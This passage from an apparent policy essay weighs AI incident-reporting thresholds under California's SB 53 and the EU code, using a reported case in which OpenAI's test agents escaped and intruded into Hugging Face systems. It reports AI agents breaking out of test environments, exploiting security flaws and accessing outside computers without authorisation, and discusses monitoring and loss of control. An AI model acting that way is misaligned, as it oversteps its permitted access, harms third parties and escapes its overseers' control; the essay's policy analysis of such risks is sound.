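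If the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after it discovered its agents' role. It acknowledged the incident publicly on 21 July and released a 37-page technical report on 26 August. A report under SB 53 needs to include only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure than a mandatory report would have guaranteed, but another company could choose to disclose nothing.

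The EU code's definition covers losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, so losing any one of these is enough. OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents during the attack, but it may still have been able to shut them down if it had known what they were doing. On a strict reading of "control", a company that can stop a system at any moment has not lost control of it, but that ability is of little use if the company does not know it should stop the system.

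"Resource acquisition" also fits only in a limited sense. The agents gained unauthorised access to computers and data, but Hugging Face did not lose ownership of them. An assessor would record an acquisition if unauthorised access is enough, but not if AI systems must end up with lasting control.

### Counting deaths or watching for early signs

Thresholds based on deaths and damage have advantages. Officials can count deaths, so a company can tell fairly well whether a duty applies, and a court can decide the matter without settling what an AI system intended. The intrusion supports this argument, because the only category in SB 53 that requires no harm is also the only one whose application to the intrusion is seriously in doubt.

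These thresholds are less precise than they look. A company and a regulator could disagree about whether a model "materially" contributed to a death, or about the value of stolen data. But courts already handle similar disputes in negligence and product liability cases, whereas they have little experience of deciding whether an AI agent was being deceptive.

The main weakness of thresholds based on harm is that they are met only after the harm has happened. If an AI system has killed 51 people, the government will probably know already, so a report within 15 days adds less than a report of a near miss would have. If the harm is irreversible, such a threshold cannot help anyone prevent it. A rule based on deaths would also never apply if people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control to AI.

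Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much the government and the public could learn about risk from an incident. They would include events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, or that show failures of safety or security. Loss of control would be sufficient for a report but not necessary. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify, and so might the earlier cases reported by Axios, in which OpenAI's models exploited security flaws and broke out of their test environments.

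OpenAI now supports a stronger law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This duty would apply before any data is stolen. But it is narrower than Arnold and Llerena's proposal, because it might not cover a model that broke out of its test environment without endangering another organisation. The government might also not learn what developers find, because monitoring is a separate duty from reporting.

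Most early signs lead to nothing, but checking them takes time. *Signals in the Noise* points out that a chatbot that gets around one of its safety restrictions has technically escaped control. Suppose developers reported 2,000 minor failures a year, four of which were signs of serious danger. Reading each report for two hours would take 4,000 hours, about the work of two officials. Investigating each one for 100 hours would take 200,000 hours, the work of about a hundred officials. It is therefore practical to collect brief reports of many incidents, but only some can be investigated thoroughly.

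Reporting duties can also discourage testing, because a company that must report the dangerous behaviour it finds can avoid the duty by looking less carefully. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, and reports that combine incidents without naming the company. They also suggest regular reports for less urgent matters, so that staff don't have to write a long account while dealing with an incident.

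OpenAI's ability thresholds apply earliest because a model can reach one without any incident. But they depend on good tests, and OpenAI, which would pay for the safeguards, judges whether its own models have reached them. The safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

The best threshold depends on the duty it triggers. A short confidential report is a small burden on a company, so a law can reasonably require one for any unauthorised access to outside systems, even if it causes no harm. A large fine or a ban on a model is more serious and needs a clearer trigger, such as deaths or expensive damage. SB 53 requires only a brief report, but its threshold is almost as high as one that might suit a much heavier duty.

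### Why one intrusion says little about extinction

The state legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called the incident a "warning shot", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They want leading AI companies to agree on the pace of development, with third parties verifying compliance. The intrusion proves that agents under test at a leading company can escape and attack others, which is a good reason to take test security more seriously. Forecasters cannot tell from it how likely this is to happen again.

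Estimating how often intrusions occur requires the number of tests without an intrusion as well as the number with one. Engadget reports that Anthropic's models also entered the systems of three outside organisations, so the two companies' models have affected at least four organisations. If each case came from a separate test, and the companies had run 1,000 comparable tests, the rate would be 0.4%. With 100,000 tests, it would be 0.004%. The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack do not count as 700 independent trials, because they communicated with one another.

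OpenAI's technical report states that the safeguards in the company's products would have detected the incident. If so, the same models might be much less likely to carry out such an intrusion in ordinary use. But companies have to test dangerous abilities, often with some safeguards off, so the test conditions were not unusual.

Even a reliable rate of intrusions would not give the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Those outcomes would require AI systems to do far more harm, or to keep control despite people's efforts to regain it. Four intrusions that people survived and contained provide no data on how often an intrusion would lead to either outcome.

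Forecasters can still update their beliefs by comparing how likely the intrusion was if AI is on course for an existential catastrophe with how likely it was otherwise. Suppose it had an 80% chance in the first case and 60% in the second. The concerned group's median forecast of 20% in the adversarial collaboration would rise to 25%, and the sceptics' 0.12% would rise to 0.16%. If the intrusion was instead ten times as likely in the first case, the forecasts would become 71% and 1.2%. Forecasters cannot tell from the incident which ratio is right, so people who disagreed about the danger beforehand can reasonably continue to disagree.

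A record of many smaller failures and of how many tests companies had run would be more informative. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If Snow's reading of the law is right, developers will not have to report intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, so these could be missing from the totals.
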